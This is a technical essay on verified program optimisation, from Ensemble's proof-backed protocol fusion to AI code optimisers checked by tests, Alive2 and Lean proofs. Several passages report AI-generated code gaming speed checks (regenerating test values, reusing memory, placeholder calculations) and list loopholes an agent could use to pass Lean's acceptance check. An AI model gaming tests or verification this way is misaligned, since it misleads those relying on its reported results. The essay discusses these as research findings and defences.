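
Most layers have nothing to do for most messages. *The Horus and Ensemble Projects* (Birman, Constable and colleagues) describes messages that cross 20 or 30 layers that take essentially no action. A layer that does act often attaches a header, a short block of data for the matching layer on the other machine. Because a layer may have to assume that it is the only one in the stack, it can add an integer-sized header to send a single bit.

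Large headers also slow down the network. On the network used in van Renesse's *Masking the Overhead of Protocol Layering*, a round trip took 75 microseconds if the message had at most 40 bytes, and at least twice as long otherwise. In Horus, Ensemble's predecessor, the fields that identified the connection alone came to about 76 bytes. Van Renesse redesigned this path by hand so that most messages carried short headers and bypassed the layers. A round trip through a four-layer stack then took 170 microseconds, compared with about 1.5 milliseconds in the original Horus.

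Birman and colleagues found that optimising by hand introduced bugs. Horus was written in C, whose semantics they considered too weak for a tool to transform the code formally, so they wrote Ensemble in OCaml, a mostly functional language whose core closely resembles the language of Nuprl.

### One layer before and after

Kreitz's *Building Reliable, High-Performance Networks with the Nuprl Proof Development System* treats a layer as a function $h$ that takes the layer's current state $s$ and an event $e$, such as a message to send, and returns a new state and a list of events for the neighbouring layers. The layer's developer states a *common-case condition* $C(s,e)$, which is true for ordinary traffic, and the tool simplifies $h$ assuming that $C$ holds.

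The layer Pt2pt delivers messages reliably from one machine to another. Its code for outgoing events works as follows, with plainer names than in the original:

```ocaml
match kind event with
| Send ->
    let peer = destination event in
    if peer = self then fail "cannot send to self";
    let queue = queue_for peer in
    let number = next_number queue in
    let body = contents event in
    store queue body header;
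    pass_down event header (Data number)
| _ -> pass_down event header Empty
```

For a message to a single machine, the code looks up the next sequence number, stores the message in a queue, and passes it down with the number in a header. The common-case condition has two parts: the event is a message of this kind, and the destination is not the sender itself. The first part makes the last line unreachable, so the tool deletes it. The second part makes the test for self-addressed messages redundant. After the tool has also replaced the local names by the expressions they stand for, two statements remain:

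```ocaml
store (queue_for (destination event)) (contents event) header;
pass_down event header (Data (next_number (queue_for (destination event))))
```

The saving across the whole layer is much larger, because most of a layer's code handles unusual events. Kreitz reports that 250–500 lines often shrink to one state update and one outgoing event. Some layers do even less in the common case. Kreitz (1999), in *Automated Fast-Track Reconfiguration of Group Communication Systems*, gives the example of Bottom, the lowest layer. When Bottom receives a broadcast from a machine with no recorded failure, it only removes an empty header and passes the message up, without changing its state.

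This is a form of *partial evaluation*, which carries out in advance the parts of a computation that depend only on what is already known. A partial evaluator typically starts from known input values, such as the limits 0 and 1000 in the patient program. Nuprl can also start from a logical condition, such as the destination not being the sender. An earlier tool, the Filter Fusion Compiler, merged protocol layers by partial evaluation, but Kreitz notes that it had handled only very simple protocols and that people had to edit its output to make it fast.

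Each simplification ends with a theorem that the short version equals the original whenever the condition holds:

$$C(s,e)\;\Longrightarrow\;h(s,e)=(s',o),$$

where $s'$ is the new state and $o$ the list of outgoing events. To prove it, the tool starts from $h(s,e)$ and repeats each recorded simplification as a proof step. This works automatically even if a person guided the original simplification.

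A layer's developer and a Nuprl expert, working together, took between two minutes and an afternoon to produce each of these theorems. The theorems covered four kinds of event: outgoing and incoming messages to one machine, and outgoing and incoming broadcasts. By 1999 the group had produced theorems for 25 of the 40 layers then in Ensemble, and the library later grew to more than 100 theorems. Each theorem depends only on its layer's code, so it remains valid for every stack that uses the layer.

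### Joining the theorems

The same simplification would scale badly to a complete stack, because the tool would have to process more than 20,000 lines of code at once. Much of the difficulty comes from the function that joins the layers, which has to allow for one event triggering several others. The tool therefore joins the finished theorems instead of the code.

Suppose that in the common case layer $U$ receives an outgoing message with header $a$, performs the state update $u$, and passes the message down with header $b$. Write this as $U: a\xrightarrow{u}b$, and write $U\,|||\,L$ for a stack with $U$ directly above $L$. The simplest *composition theorem* is then

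$$U: a\xrightarrow{\,u\,}b\ \text{ and }\ L: b\xrightarrow{\,v\,}c\;\Longrightarrow\;U\,|||\,L:\ a\xrightarrow{\,u;\,v\,}c.$$

The joined stack performs both updates and sends the message on with header $c$. Its common-case condition is that both layers' conditions hold.

Proving this was hard, even though it looks obvious, because the joining function is recursive and an event can in principle travel up and down the stack several times before it leaves. Someone had to reason about that function once, and afterwards the theorem replaced thousands of simplification steps. The group proved 12 composition theorems for the most common combinations of events that pass straight through a layer, bounce back, or split into several.

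In a stack of three layers, Pt2pt is at the top, Mnak in the middle and Bottom below. For an ordinary outgoing message to one machine, Mnak and Bottom change no state, and each adds an empty header. The theorem for the stack therefore contains only Pt2pt's state update and a single message with three nested headers. It applies when Pt2pt's two requirements are met and Bottom is enabled.

Application developers do not need to know any of this. They give the tool the names of their layers, and in under 30 seconds it generates the optimised code and proves eight stack theorems, two for each kind of event, one with header compression and one without.

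### The test and the fallback

The resulting program first tests the common-case condition. If it holds, the program runs the short code $f$, called the *bypass*; if not, it runs the original stack $S$. Thus

$$F(s,e)=f(s,e)\ \text{ if } C(s,e)\text{ holds,}\qquad F(s,e)=S(s,e)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The stack theorem guarantees that $f(s,e)=S(s,e)$ in the first case, and in the second case the program runs $S$. So $F$ equals $S$ for every event, whether or not the chosen condition is common. A poor choice can make the program slower but not incorrect, so the condition could come from usage statistics, or even from an AI agent, and nobody would have to trust its source.

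LLVM uses a similar pattern for indirect calls, testing for the usual target and keeping the original call for other targets. Ensemble guards the path through an entire stack rather than a single call.

The test runs for every event, so it has to be quick. Ensemble's conditions mostly concern the type of a message and a few stored values, so they are quick to check. In the patient program, the clipping module does nothing if every reading is already between 0 and 1000, but checking that condition means looking at all million readings, which takes about as much work as clipping them.

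The fallback also limits how far fusion can go. The bypass and the original stack share state, so the bypass has to leave each layer's data in the form the original code expects. An engineer designing the whole stack at once could merge or rearrange that data. The shipped program is also larger, because it contains the original stack as well as the bypass.

### Header compression

The stack theorem also specifies which headers a message has when it reaches the network. In the three-layer example, two of the headers are empty and the third always has the same structure, so only the sequence number and the application's data vary. The tool generates a function, `compress`, that replaces the nested headers with the short tag `OptSend` and the sequence number. On the receiving machine, `expand` rebuilds the full headers. The usual headers of a broadcast get a different short tag, `OptCast`. A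 message whose headers fit neither pattern gets the tag `Normal` and keeps all its headers.

The tool wraps the stack in these two functions and optimises it again. The bypass then creates the short header without building the long one first. Uncommon messages take slightly longer because the program runs the functions separately, though Kreitz calls the difference hardly measurable.

Compression changes the bytes that the machines exchange. Without it, a fused stack sends the same messages as the original, and one machine could switch to the fused version without the others noticing. With it, a machine that still runs the original stack cannot read the messages. If network traffic counts as observable behaviour, the compressed program does not refine the original one. What stays the same is the communication between the applications at the two ends, provided that

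$$\mathrm{expand}(\mathrm{compress}(a))=a\quad\text{for every header }a$$

and that both machines use the same pair of functions. Kreitz's theorem for a compressed stack compares the bypass with the wrapped stack on one machine. It does not establish that the other machine has a matching wrapper.

Ensemble has a mechanism that could provide this agreement. According to Birman and colleagues, all members of a group have identical stacks, and when the group changes its stack, Ensemble has every member install the new one at the same point in the message sequence.

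Van Renesse's earlier scheme for Horus replaced the 76 bytes of connection data with a random 62-bit number that the two ends had not agreed on beforehand. The first message carried both the data and the number, so that the receiver could learn which connection the number identified. If the network lost that message, the receiver discarded the next one because it did not recognise the number. The scheme relied on one of the layers to resend the messages, and van Renesse suggested that agreeing on the number in advance might be better.

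### How much faster the stacks became

Kreitz, citing the experiments by Liu and colleagues, reports that the optimised code outperformed the best existing version of Ensemble by a factor of 3 to 5 in common applications with ten or more layers. This was a demanding comparison. *Distributed communication in ML* describes Ensemble as the lowest-delay reliable group communication system then available, and the generated code had to run in Ensemble's functional version, which was typically about 50% slower than the imperative version it was competing with.

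Kreitz's 1999 paper also mentions speedups of 30 to 50, but those came from earlier experiments, not the Nuprl tool. According to Birman and colleagues, the tool's speedups were comparable to those van Renesse had achieved by hand.

The gain in a particular application depends on how often its messages qualify for the bypass. If a share $p$ of the original processing time goes to common messages, and the bypass handles them $k$ times faster, the overall speedup is

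$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k},$$

ignoring the cost of the test. With $k=4$, the application runs about 3.5 times faster if $p$ is 95%, but only 1.6 times faster if $p$ is 50%. A network that keeps losing messages would benefit much less than a reliable one.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorems establish equality with the original stack, and Kreitz states that they assume nothing about whether that stack is correct. In a separate project, Hickey, Lynch and van Renesse (1999) checked the layers themselves by modelling them as abstract state machines. They found a subtle bug, which the optimiser would have preserved, in the original implementation of a layer that puts messages in the same order on every machine.

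The proofs also depend on a description of OCaml that Kreitz's group wrote in Nuprl, using 220 definitions based on the manual's informal explanations and the compiler's behaviour. The manual does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the definitions usually follow the compiler's order. If a later compiler used a different order, the proofs might no longer apply to the program it produced from the same source. The description leaves out floating-point operations and objects, among other features.

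One tool translates the OCaml source into Nuprl's language, and another prints the optimised version as OCaml text, which the ordinary compiler translates. Both tools and the compiler belong to the trusted base, as does OCaml's runtime system. Birman and colleagues describe the finished program as proved equivalent to the original in all cases. However, the stack theorems cover the individual fast paths, and when the tool assembles these into a program, it also postpones state updates until after the message is sent or delivered.

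This postponement matters in Pt2pt because the original code looks up the sequence number before adding the message to the queue, while the two-line version adds the message first. If adding a message advances the number, as one would expect, running the two lines in the printed order would put the wrong number in the header. Postponing the update restores the original order, so the generated code may well be correct.

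The same issue affects the rule for replacing a name with the expression it stands for. Kreitz requires that the expression have no side effects, but this is not enough if it reads data that can change. Suppose `r` holds 0. The first line below returns 0, and the second returns 1:

```ocaml
let x = !r in (r := 1; x)
(r := 1; !r)
```

Reading `r` has no side effect, but the replacement changes the result because it moves the read after the write. Kreitz states that the tool builds its proofs from Nuprl's basic inference rules. If so, Nuprl should reject such a replacement even when a person or the simplifier misses the error, but it can do this only if its description of OCaml represents the stored data accurately.

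### Whether the method spread

Ensemble suited this method unusually well because every layer has the same interface and follows the same coding conventions, one function joins all the layers, and most of the code is functional. Kreitz's tools rely on this regularity. One isolates the relevant part of any layer by applying a fixed series of steps, without a search. Kreitz thought the approach could extend to file systems, optimising compilers and perhaps an entire operating-system kernel, provided someone could precisely describe the components and how they fit together, but he reported no trials outside Ensemble.

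Ensemble's users included a fault-tolerance test bed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a multiplayer game and some financial database tools. In January 2000, Birman and colleagues described Horus and Ensemble as largely finished projects with modest communities, and were turning to other protocols, though they still expected the technology to reach mass-market products within a few years. The *Ensemble Reference Manual* (Hayden and Rodeh, 2004) still listed support for formal methods among the toolkit's purposes. None of this is evidence that anyone outside the Cornell group used the optimiser.

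The later systems described so far each use only part of the method. Click's tools specialise a configuration the user has assembled from modules, but they supply no proof. Compilers such as CompCert combine a proof for each pass into a proof of the whole compiler, but the passes are steps of the compiler, not modules of the user's program. In Ensemble, experts did the proof work for each layer once, and a tool handled the proof for each new stack in seconds.

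## AI optimisers that must prove their rewrites

Ensemble's optimiser could build its proofs automatically because it used a limited range of simplifications and recorded each one. An AI may replace the whole algorithm and leave no such record. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies of language models in compilation. In some, the model only picks from transformations that a compiler already offers, so the result is as reliable as the compiler, but the model cannot invent new optimisations. In others, the model rewrites the program directly, so its output needs a separate check.

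A small checker can reject any rewritten program that comes without a valid proof of equivalence to the original, as in translation validation. Nobody then has to trust the searcher that proposes the rewrites, so it can be an AI that makes many mistakes, or even a random process.

### Random search for cryptographic code

Programmers still write many time-critical cryptographic routines directly in assembly, because compilers produce slower code. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) automates this work with a random search. The tool starts from correct assembly code, makes a random change, such as reordering two instructions, and times the result on the processor that will run it. It keeps the change if the code runs faster, then repeats. Timing each version avoids the need to predict how instruction order affects speed, which is hard on a modern processor.

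An equivalence checker then compares the winning assembly code with the original high-level program. Kuepper and colleagues proved this checker correct in Rocq, so neither the search nor the timing has to be trusted. The guarantee still depends on the proof assistant and on the definitions of the source language and the processor's instructions.

The generated code was significantly faster than what GCC or Clang produced. On Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors, it also set speed records for the arithmetic behind the elliptic curves Curve25519, which is part of the standard for secure web connections, and secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. According to the team's entry for the Humies, a prize for computer-generated results that rival human work, the team measured these records against the best results in SUPERCOP, a public benchmark collection that includes handwritten assembly.

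These routines suit the method unusually well. They are short and have no loops, so the checker never needs a loop invariant. They also run often enough to justify a long search. The search keeps the algorithm and improves only its translation into instructions.

### Tests as the only check

Language models can change the algorithm too. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that counts the total number of 1 bits in the integers from 1 to $k$. LLVM keeps both nested loops, but a language model replaced them with a formula that needs only about $\log k$ steps. The paper's system alternates such rewrites with ordinary compiler passes and achieved mean speedups of up to 1.25 times over Clang's highest standard optimisation level. It accepts a program if it passes tests written by another AI agent.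 Those tests have many errors to catch. In studies the paper cites, between 10% and 90% of AI rewrites were incorrect, depending on the model and the prompt.

Tests are even less reliable when an AI's reward depends on speed, because a program that skips work on untested inputs scores well. Ye and colleagues cite a system that appeared to become six times faster because it regenerated the test values on demand instead of storing them.

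The largest audit of such tests concerns *GPU kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. Developers usually run an AI-written kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accept it if the results are close to those of a reference program. Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied stricter checks to 2,638 kernels from a public collection in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. They ran each kernel on inputs of other sizes and on extreme values, repeated runs to see whether the results changed, and checked how it handled infinities and *NaN* ("not a number"), the value that operations such as 0/0 return.

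Shah and Shrestha found that 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, failed a check in a way that rounding error could not explain. Of these, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity, which can hide the fact that a calculation has gone wrong. Without the check for this defect, the share of kernels that fail drops to 8.7%. Some kernel developers might never have intended to support inputs that produce NaN or infinity, but Shah and Shrestha argue that any difference in behaviour counts because each kernel was offered as a drop-in replacement for a specific reference program.

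If failures that involve a rounding tolerance also count, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one fault, or 42.9% without the check on NaN and infinity. The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter checks rejected, while the reverse happened for only 14. However, Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 broken outright and eight faulty only under a strict enough tolerance. They set aside the other seven as out of scope. The collection also does not record which kernels its developers judged correct, so the audit treats a recorded speedup as a sign of acceptance.

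One kernel in the collection multiplies matrices 4.04 times faster than its reference because it returns the same piece of memory on every call. Each call therefore overwrites the previous result, even if the caller still needs it. A test that checks one result at a time cannot detect this. A system that rewards measured speed would have rewarded this defect, though the audit does not establish that an AI deliberately exploited the tests.

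A second language model can act as a stricter judge. In *More with Less (2026)*, a study of AI translation of parallel scientific code, such a judge examined 999 programs and rejected 117 (11.7%) that had passed an earlier check of their output. The most common fault was a placeholder instead of the real calculation. But the judge can also be wrong. *T-LLM Compiler*, by Fazel, Gamage and others (2026), combines a language-model judge with a *bounded model checker*, a tool that examines all runs up to a fixed length. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for this combination, but don't say whether this is the share of wrong programs that it accepted or the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Either way, the combination is far too unreliable to replace an audit of the fused code.

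### Alive2 as gatekeeper and teacher

An optimiser that works on LLVM's intermediate representation can check rewrites with Alive2 and keep the original code whenever Alive2 finds a mismatch or runs out of time. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2025) did this for AI rewrites that process several elements of a loop at once. Alive2 verified about 38% of them, and the program gains no speed from the rest. Alive2 showed that some of the rejected rewrites were wrong even though they had passed their tests. Others may have been correct but too hard for it to verify.

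Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, raised this share by using Alive2 during training. They took a small language model with three billion parameters and trained it to imitate `instcombine`, the LLVM pass that replaces short sequences of instructions with cheaper ones. For each attempt, the reward was

$$r=t\,(1+a\,(1+m))+b.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the answer has the right format, $a$ is 1 if Alive2 accepts it, and $m$ is 1 if it is identical to LLVM's own output; each is otherwise 0. The last term, $b$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures textual similarity to LLVM's output, so the model gets some credit for coming close. Fang and colleagues also trained the model on its own mistakes together with Alive2's error messages, and in a final stage they rewarded faster code.

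Any correctness check will accept an unchanged copy of the input. Alive2 accepted 73.2% of the untrained model's answers, but most of these were copies, and only 16.4% of the model's answers were both correct and different from the input. Alive2 accepted 89.9% of the trained model's answers on 4,386 test functions, and only 1.5% were copies. The trained model's code ran 2.30 times faster than unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. The model did better than `instcombine` on 20.1% of the functions and worse on 22.6%. Taking the faster version of each function gave a 17% gain over `instcombine` alone, so the AI was more useful as a supplement to the compiler than as a replacement.

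Fang and colleagues also found a couple of cases in which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of its limits on loops. Such errors were rare because `instcombine` hardly changes loops. Fusion does, so an AI trained against a bounded checker could learn rewrites that are correct only for the number of iterations the checker covers.

Models may also make too few changes. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) trained a model to imitate Wyvern, a tool that postpones calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. All of the model's changes were correct according to Alive2, but it made fewer of them, and the resulting programs took on average nearly twice as long to run as Wyvern's. The study attributes the smaller number of changes to the verification requirement.

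### Searching for a program and its proof together

Ye and colleagues use Lean as the checker, which removes the bound on loops. Given a reference function $f$, the agent has to solve

$$\min_{f'}\;t_{\mathcal B}(f')\quad\text{subject to a proof that } f(x)=f'(x)\text{ for every }x,$$

where $t_{\mathcal B}$ is the running time on a fixed set of inputs $\mathcal B$. It searches for the program and the proof at the same time, because the fastest program may be too hard to prove equivalent, and a program with an easy proof may be hardly any faster. If Lean rejects a proof, the agent does not know whether the new program is wrong or the proof merely incomplete.

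The acceptance check closes three loopholes besides altered references and added axioms. Lean lets a programmer attach separate machine code to a definition, so an agent could prove a theorem about one program and have the computer run another. An agent could also redefine what "equal" means for a type of data, or justify a step by running compiled code instead of proving it.

After accepting a rewrite, the system registers the rewrite's theorem with Lean's compiler as a replacement rule. The compiled program therefore calls $f'$, although the source code that auditors read still calls $f$.

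#### From recursion to a table

One of the test functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. In 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, for example from 1, 2, 5. The reference works through the list and at each number tries both taking it and skipping it. Write $H(xs,p)$ for the longest subsequence it can still build from the remaining list $xs$ if the last number it took was $p$, with $p=-\infty$ at the start. For a list that begins with $x$ and continues with $xs$,

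$$H(x{::}xs,\,p)=\begin{cases}\max\bigl(1+H(xs,x),\;H(xs,p)\bigr)&\text{if }x>p,\\ H(xs,p)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An empty list gives 0. If the numbers are already in increasing order, both options are always available, so each additional number doubles the work. Twenty numbers produce about a million branches.

The agent's version fills in a table from the end of the list. For each number, it stores the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there:

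| Number | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

To find the entry for 1, it takes the greatest length recorded for the larger numbers to the right, which is 2, and adds 1. The answer for the whole list is the greatest length in the table. For twenty numbers, this takes 210 lookups instead of a million branches.

The two programs organise their work differently, so the proof needs a statement that connects them. Let $T(xs)$ be the table for $xs$, and let $Q(T,p)$ be the greatest length in it among numbers larger than $p$, or 0 if there are none. The agent proved that

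$$Q(T(xs),p)=H(xs,p)\quad\text{for every list }xs\text{ and every }p.$$

The proof is by induction on the list. Both sides are 0 for an empty list. Adding $x$ at the front adds an entry to the table with value $1+Q(T(xs),x)$, which equals $1+H(xs,x)$ by the induction hypothesis. If $x>p$, both programs return the larger of this value and their previous result. Otherwise, both ignore $x$. The statement has to cover every $p$ because the reference changes $p$ as it runs.

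On 261 test inputs, the new version ran about 4,468 times faster.

The same technique should work for the patient program. Its reference in Lean would build a list of clipped readings and then sum it. A fused version would clip each reading and immediately add it to a running total. To connect the two, one would prove, also by induction, that a fused loop starting from any total $a$ returns $a$ plus the sum of the clipped list. The C optimiser had to establish that the buffers did not overlap, but this is unnecessary in Lean, where changing one list never affects another.

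### Specialising behind a guard

Sometimes a faster program is correct only on the inputs that occur in practice. Ye and colleagues describe how an agent could still use it. The agent states a condition $P$ that a program can test, writes a specialised version $g$ of the original program $f$, and proves that $f(x)=g(x)$ whenever $P(x)$ holds. The finished program tests $P$ and runs $g$ if the condition holds and $f$ if it fails. Ensemble's bypass works the same way, but here the AI chooses the condition and writes the proof.

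In the patient program, the reference might add the readings as integers of unlimited size, while $g$ uses faster 32-bit arithmetic. The condition for using $g$ is that there are at most 2,147,483 readings, which the program can test with one check of the list's length. If the auditors have approved an interface that guarantees at most a million readings, and someone proves that the calling module stays within that limit, the team can ship $g$ alone and drop both the test and the slow version. The guarantee, written to make the modules easier to review, would then help the optimiser as well.

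The proof also makes it safe to show the agent typical inputs, because the agent can use them to decide which cases run fast but can't change the correct outputs. Ye and colleagues required equality on all valid inputs but withheld the timing inputs from the agent, so they did not measure how much speed showing them would gain.

### The results in Lean

The first experiment used 189 short functions from Verina, a collection of Lean programming tasks. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received each function separately and got a second try at 54 that it had failed to speed up. For the second experiment, Ye and colleagues used 17 applications that AI agents had translated into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. Here the agent chose which functions to rewrite. The table gives the speed of the new code relative to the code in the first column, so 2 means twice as fast.

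| Compared with | Faster | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference functions in Verina | 156 of 189 | 1.851 | 1.117 |
| Original Lean versions of rewritten functions in the applications | 92 of 92 | 1.864 | 1.402 |
| Whole applications in Lean before optimisation | 47 of 51 scenarios | 1.120 | 1.077 |
| Whole applications in their original languages | 3 of 51 scenarios | 0.148 | 0.160 |

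A few huge speedups raise the mean for Verina well above the median. The largest, 128,292-fold, came from replacing a term-by-term sum with a formula. Only 38 of the functions became more than twice as fast. Verina's reference programs are written for simplicity rather than speed, as the reference program in a four-step process would be, so large speedups were easier to find than in code that someone had already tuned.

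Several rewrites depended on a fact about the problem that a compiler would be unlikely to discover. One reference counts how often each element of a list occurs and then looks for an element that fills more than half the list. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the list's length, and it ran 3.74 times faster. To justify stopping early, the agent proved that two different elements cannot both fill more than half the list.

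In the applications, many rewrites removed the kind of waste that small modules create. Each time Cheat, a program for looking up command-line notes, needed a note sheet, it built a combined list of all its sheets and searched it. The agent's version searches the original data directly, starting from the end because the last sheet with a given title takes precedence. It ran 5.46 times faster than the Lean version it replaced and 20.36 times faster than the equivalent Go code, which also builds the list.

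Whole applications gained much less, because they spend most of their time in other code. If every rewritten function became 1.864 times faster and the application became 1.120 times faster, those functions would have taken about 23% of the application's original running time. On that rough estimate, even reducing their running time to zero would make the application only 1.3 times faster.

Timing errors could also account for gains of this size. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, PIE, in which one of two identical programs appeared 1.12 times faster on average. To guard against this, they ran nine paired trials and alternated the order. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since all 17 applications became faster on average, but a gain of a few per cent in any one application deserves caution.

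### Limits of the Lean experiments

The main practical drawback is the slowdown from translating programs into Lean. The optimised applications still took nearly seven times as long to run as the originals in C, C++, Go or Rust, so their 12% gain recovered only a small part of the lost speed. Lean programs manage memory automatically by counting references to each piece of data, and the agents could not change that. Ye and colleagues suggest that future agents could write explicit memory layouts or vector instructions and prove that these implement the Lean reference, as CryptOpt does for assembly, but they have not tried this.

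The proofs also start from the Lean translation, and only tests connect that translation to the original program. These tests caught only 101 of the 190 faults that Ye and colleagues planted to measure the tests' quality. The translation of 7-Zip, a file archiver with about 250,000 lines of source code, passed only 63% of the tests that the original passed. This gap matters for existing software, but if an AI writes the modular source in Lean from the start and people audit that version, there is no earlier program for it to match.

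The agents rewrote only functions that don't perform input or output or call code in other languages. Reading and writing files therefore took as long as before. Ye and colleagues suggest modelling these operations by treating a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends.

Exact equality also rules out adding floating-point numbers in a different order, which fast GPU kernels routinely do. Requiring a proof of exact equality would have caught the kernels that mishandled NaN, but it would also have rejected many good kernels.

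The most important restriction for fusion is that Ye and colleagues measured only rewrites of individual functions, not whole modules. An agent can remove a list that one function builds and immediately searches, but they did not test whether it can merge several modules that share a data format. Such a merge might bring a larger gain and require a much longer proof.

They also did not run the agents without the proof requirement, so it is unknown how much speed is lost because of it. An agent might avoid a promising rewrite because the proof looks difficult, much as the model that imitated Wyvern seems to have become too cautious. Ye and colleagues propose comparing agents with and without the requirement on the same budget.

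## How much of the gain of integral co-design fusion can recover

A fused program can fall short of integral co-design in two ways. The optimiser may fail to find the fastest program that refines the source, or that program may itself be slower than a design the source rules out. Write $t(P)$ for the running time of program $P$ on its usual workload, $F$ for the program that fusion produces, $F^*$ for the fastest program that refines the modular source, and $G^*$ for the fastest program that meets the users' real need. Then

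$$t(F)-t(G^*)=\underbrace{t(F)-t(F^*)}_{\text{search shortfall}}+\underbrace{t(F^*)-t(G^*)}_{\text{permission shortfall}}.$$

Suppose the three programs take 10, 7 and 2 milliseconds. A better optimiser could save at most 3 milliseconds, and saving the other 5 would require changing the source. The same split applies to weight or cost. A trailer specification that requires separate springs has a permission shortfall, because it rules out bodywork that doubles as the suspension.

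Nobody knows $t(F^*)$ or $t(G^*)$ for a realistic program, so experiments compare generated code with the best expert-written code. Generated code can beat expert code because experts also search for fast code and may not find the optimum.

### Why no optimiser always finds the best program

No optimiser can always find the fastest program equivalent to the one it is given. For any program $Q$, let $P_Q$ be the program that takes a whole number $n$, runs $Q$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $Q$ has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If $Q$ runs forever, $P_Q$ always returns 0, and the fastest equivalent program is the single instruction `return 0`. If $Q$ finishes, that instruction gives the wrong answer for large $n$. An optimiser that always found the fastest equivalent program would therefore turn $P_Q$ into `return 0` exactly when $Q$ runs forever, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program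 can decide for every $Q$ whether it runs forever.

Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but there are far too many candidate programs to try them all, so practical optimisers search only a small fraction. *Superoptimisers*, for example, look for the best short sequence of instructions, and Ye and colleagues note that these tools cannot find anything outside the representation they search. An optimiser can still do very well on a particular program.

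### Parnas's over-specified order

A permission shortfall can come from one sentence in an interface. In Parnas's index program, a module called the circular shifter gives the others access to every rotation of every line, and the alphabetiser then sorts them. The interface fixed how the shifter numbers the rotations. Those of the first line come first, and within a line each rotation moves one more word to the end. For the lines "red fox" and "big cat", the rotations are:

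1. red fox
2. fox red
3. big cat
4. cat big

The alphabetiser has to work out that the sorted order is 3, 4, 2, 1. A different shifter would produce the rotations already sorted. The alphabetiser's set-up routine would then be empty, and its function for looking up the $i$th rotation in sorted order would return $i$. But the interface forbids this shifter, because rotation 1 has to be "red fox" rather than "big cat". Parnas called the fixed order a design error. He proposed requiring only that the table contain each rotation exactly once and that a function identify the line each rotation came from.

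Whether the fixed order would slow down a fused program depends on what the checker compares. If it compares every function that the shifter exports, the sorted version fails. If it compares only the printed index, nobody can observe the numbering, so a program that generates the rotations in sorted order refines the source. The optimiser is then allowed to use the sorted design but may not find it, because it would have to invent the design and prove that both programs print the same index.

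Parnas's looser interface allows 24 orders for these four rotations instead of one, and $n!$ orders for $n$ rotations. This gives the optimiser more freedom but requires the auditors to accept more outcomes. The order usually makes no difference to the printed index, but it can when two rotations read the same. If the two lines are "red fox" and "fox red", the first line and a rotation of the second both read "red fox". Parnas mentions that a more sophisticated program would mark where each original line starts. The two entries would then look different in print, and their order could depend on the shifter's numbering.

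An auditor would not discover this by running the reference program, since any one program produces only one order. For the same reason, a reference program alone cannot express a loose specification, so somebody has to state separately which differences are acceptable. Ye and colleagues advise deriving that statement from what callers can observe.

### Attention without the score matrix

The best-studied fusion of recent years needs only permission to round differently. *Attention* is the step in a language model that lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on information from other tokens. It usually consists of several *heads*, which do the same calculation on different data. In one head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of $d$ numbers. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists, one token per row, the head computes

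$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

A programmer would naturally write three modules. The first computes a score for every pair of tokens from the queries and keys. The second, *softmax*, turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third uses the weights to average the values.

For 4,096 tokens, an attention head of width 64 and 2-byte numbers, the three inputs and the output take $4096\times64\times2$ bytes each, or 0.52 MB. The score matrix takes $4096\times4096\times2$ bytes, or 33.6 MB. The modules write the scores and read them back, then do the same with the attention weights. This creates 134 MB of memory traffic between modules, compared with 2.1 MB for the inputs and output combined. FlashAttention, a kernel that Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the matrix.

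The obstacle to simply merging the loops is in the softmax. For one query with scores $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the result is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{x_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The exponentials soon become too large for the usual 2-byte format, which goes up to 65,504, while $e^{12}$ is already about 163,000. Programs therefore subtract the largest score, $m$, from every score before exponentiating. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^m$, so the result does not change. But a program can find $m$ only after it has computed the whole row. It also has to process many queries at once to reuse each key it loads, and their rows do not all fit in the chip's small, fast memory.

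The way out is to use the largest score so far and correct the totals whenever it changes. Start with $m_0=-\infty$, $d_0=0$ and $o_0=0$, and for each new score compute

$$\begin{aligned}
m_j&=\max(m_{j-1},x_j),\\
d_j&=d_{j-1}\,e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}+e^{x_j-m_j},\\
o_j&=o_{j-1}\,e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}+e^{x_j-m_j}\,v_j.
\end{aligned}$$

The claim is that after $j$ scores,

$$d_j=\sum_{i=1}^{j}e^{x_i-m_j}.$$

It holds for the first score, where both sides are 1. If it holds for $j-1$, then multiplying the old total by $e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}$ replaces $m_{j-1}$ with $m_j$ in every term, because $e^{x_i-m_{j-1}}\,e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}=e^{x_i-m_j}$. Adding the new term completes the sum. The same argument works for $o_j$, so the final answer is $o_N/d_N$.

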